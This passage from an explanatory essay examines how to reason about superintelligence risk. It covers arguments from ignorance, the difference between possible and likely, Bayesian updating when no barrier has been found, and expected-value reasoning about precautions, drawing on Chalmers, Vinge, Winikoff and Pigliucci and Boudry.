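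This argument covers all ordinary computers at once, so it has the right form for denying the second and third claims, at least for those machines. But its premises are doubtful. Chalmers points out that mice, apes and Einstein could all be at the Turing level, so intelligence can vary enormously within it. He sees little reason to think humans are above it. If we are, some natural process must be responsible, and engineers might be able to use it in a machine. An AI that could manipulate such processes might also be able to build a system above its own level.

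Calling a belief brittle is also a weaker claim than calling it false. If one premise of an argument fails, the conclusion loses that argument's support but may still be true for another reason.

### From possible to likely, and from unlikely to impossible

Some people defend the claim that superintelligence is possible and then act as if they had shown that it is likely. Newport's best guess is that this happened after the release of ChatGPT, when people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* someone built superintelligence began asking what would happen *when* someone did. Fisher and Severini describe a clearer case. In 1983, Vinge declared the singularity inevitable while saying that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Without some account of that process, he had little support for calling the singularity even likely, let alone inevitable.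 A decade later he proposed mechanisms, including competition.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in their 2025 book that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they give three reasons:

- some companies plan to build it and expect to profit;
- AI could automate AI research;
- the laws of physics don't forbid it, just as they didn't forbid aeroplanes or nuclear weapons.

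Together these are an argument for likelihood, whether or not it succeeds. Relying on the aeroplanes alone would repeat Vinge's mistake, because a list of successful inventions leaves out everything that physics allows but nobody has built.

The opposite error is to show that something is unlikely, or beyond current methods, and then conclude that it is impossible. If Rapaport is right, Landgrebe and Smith do this when they argue from the limits of known mathematics that human-level AI can never exist. Chollet's essay on self-improving machines has appeared under two titles. MIRI's reply cites it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but a later Lifeboat Foundation repost is titled "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", which is a much easier claim to defend.

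### No known barrier and no known method

Supporters often say that nobody knows of a barrier to superintelligence, and sceptics often say that nobody knows how to build it. Both are *arguments from ignorance*, which treat a lack of evidence for one view as support for the opposite. CAUL OER Collective's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a manufacturer who says a pesticide is safe because nobody has evidence that it isn't. If nobody has tested the pesticide, the lack of evidence gives no reason to think it is safe.

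Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that the only way to prove that computers can't match some part of human thought is to prove that this part isn't computable, and that there is no accepted proof of this. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level AI is logically impossible, but it doesn't prove that all human thought is computable.

Some arguments from ignorance are good. Pigliucci and Boudry consider it reasonable for a biologist to assume that a newly discovered species uses DNA, since nothing suggests otherwise. They contrast this with the reasoning of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who accused people of being communist sympathizers because nothing in the files disproved it. The two arguments have the same form, but biologists know that other species use DNA, while McCarthy had no comparable reason to suspect the people he accused.

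It also matters whether evidence would have turned up by now. Suppose you start out thinking that there is a probability p of a barrier near the human level, and that if there is one, research so far had a probability d of finding it. If nobody has found one, the probability of a barrier becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a barrier to intelligence far beyond the human level has a 50% chance of existing, and a search would have a 90% chance of finding it if it did, then failing to find one lowers the probability that it exists to about 9%. If the search would have only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 47%, so failing to find a barrier is almost no evidence against one.

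The lack of a known barrier is evidence against one when people have looked where a barrier would be likely to appear. Physicists have spent decades studying the limits on computation, and the limits they have found leave room for far more computation than a brain seems to do. Chess and Go provide even better evidence, because machines have surpassed humans at both and would have run into any barrier at the human level. Nobody has done anything comparable for political judgement, so the lack of a known barrier there means little.

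The lack of a known method is good evidence that superintelligence won't arrive soon, but much weaker evidence that it won't arrive within a century. If someone were going to switch on a superintelligence next month, the method would probably exist already, and other researchers might well have noticed signs of it. But in 1900, nobody had a method for getting power from atomic nuclei, and by 1942 Enrico Fermi's team had a working reactor. Nobody in 1900 had a method for perpetual motion either, but unlike nuclear power, it faced a known barrier. Perpetual motion breaks the laws of thermodynamics, so nobody will ever find a method for it.

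### Belief and action

It can be reasonable to take precautions against a danger before there is enough evidence to believe it is real. Pigliucci and Boudry call the burden of proof *evidential* when people only want to know what is true, and *prudential* when one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other. Dare and Kingsbury describe a handyman who needs to borrow a customer's ladder to clean the gutters. Because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutters dirty, he can reasonably ask for an assurance that the ladder is safe, even though his caution isn't evidence that it is broken.

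As a simple rule, a precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of a disaster, r is the share of that probability the precaution would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion, and a research programme would reduce that chance by a twentieth. The programme is worth up to $5 billion. If the possible loss were $20 trillion, it would be worth up to $10 billion, but the chance of disaster would still be 1%. High stakes can justify spending more, but they don't make the disaster any more likely.

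Chalmers reasons this way when he says that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This also partly answers Winikoff's worry that alarm about superintelligence draws attention away from more immediate problems. A worldwide ban would need a stronger case, because C would have to include all the benefits people gave up.

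Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, criticise the argument that we needn't worry because we are unsure. They compare waiting for clear signs of danger to buying a fire extinguisher once your house is on fire. This is a good argument for starting early on precautions that take a long time to prepare. But uncertainty isn't itself a reason to worry, and Pigliucci and Boudry warn that caution can paralyse public policy if people ignore how likely the danger is.

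A common objection is that this reasoning would let us fear anything. Winikoff says that we know asteroid strikes are possible because they have happened, but that superintelligence is pure speculation, and that we might as well worry about "cats developing telepathy and taking over the world".

Waiting until something has happened is too strict a test, since no nuclear weapon had exploded before 1945. Telepathic cats are also a poor comparison, because telepathy in cats would conflict with what we know about brains and nobody is trying to produce it. For superintelligence, there is an argument from the brain's limits, machines already beat us at some tasks, and wealthy companies say they are trying to build it. These points make superintelligence far more probable than telepathic cats, though they don't show that it is likely.

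The objection is much stronger against people who rely on the stakes alone. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10²⁰ future lives is an expected loss of 100 million lives, which would seem to justify almost any precaution. But nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a trillion trillion, and at the smaller chance the expected loss is a ten-thousandth of a life.

Pascal's wager has a similar problem. Pascal argued that the risk of eternal damnation makes it prudent to believe in God. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that he assumed a God who punishes unbelievers, and that a God might instead reward sceptics for thinking critically. In the same way, someone could imagine a plague that only a superintelligence could stop, in which case banning superintelligence would doom everyone. High stakes justify precautions only when there is independent evidence that the probability of harm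 isn't negligible. A reasoned estimate of 1% can meet that condition, unlike a tiny number that someone chose because it is hard to rule out.
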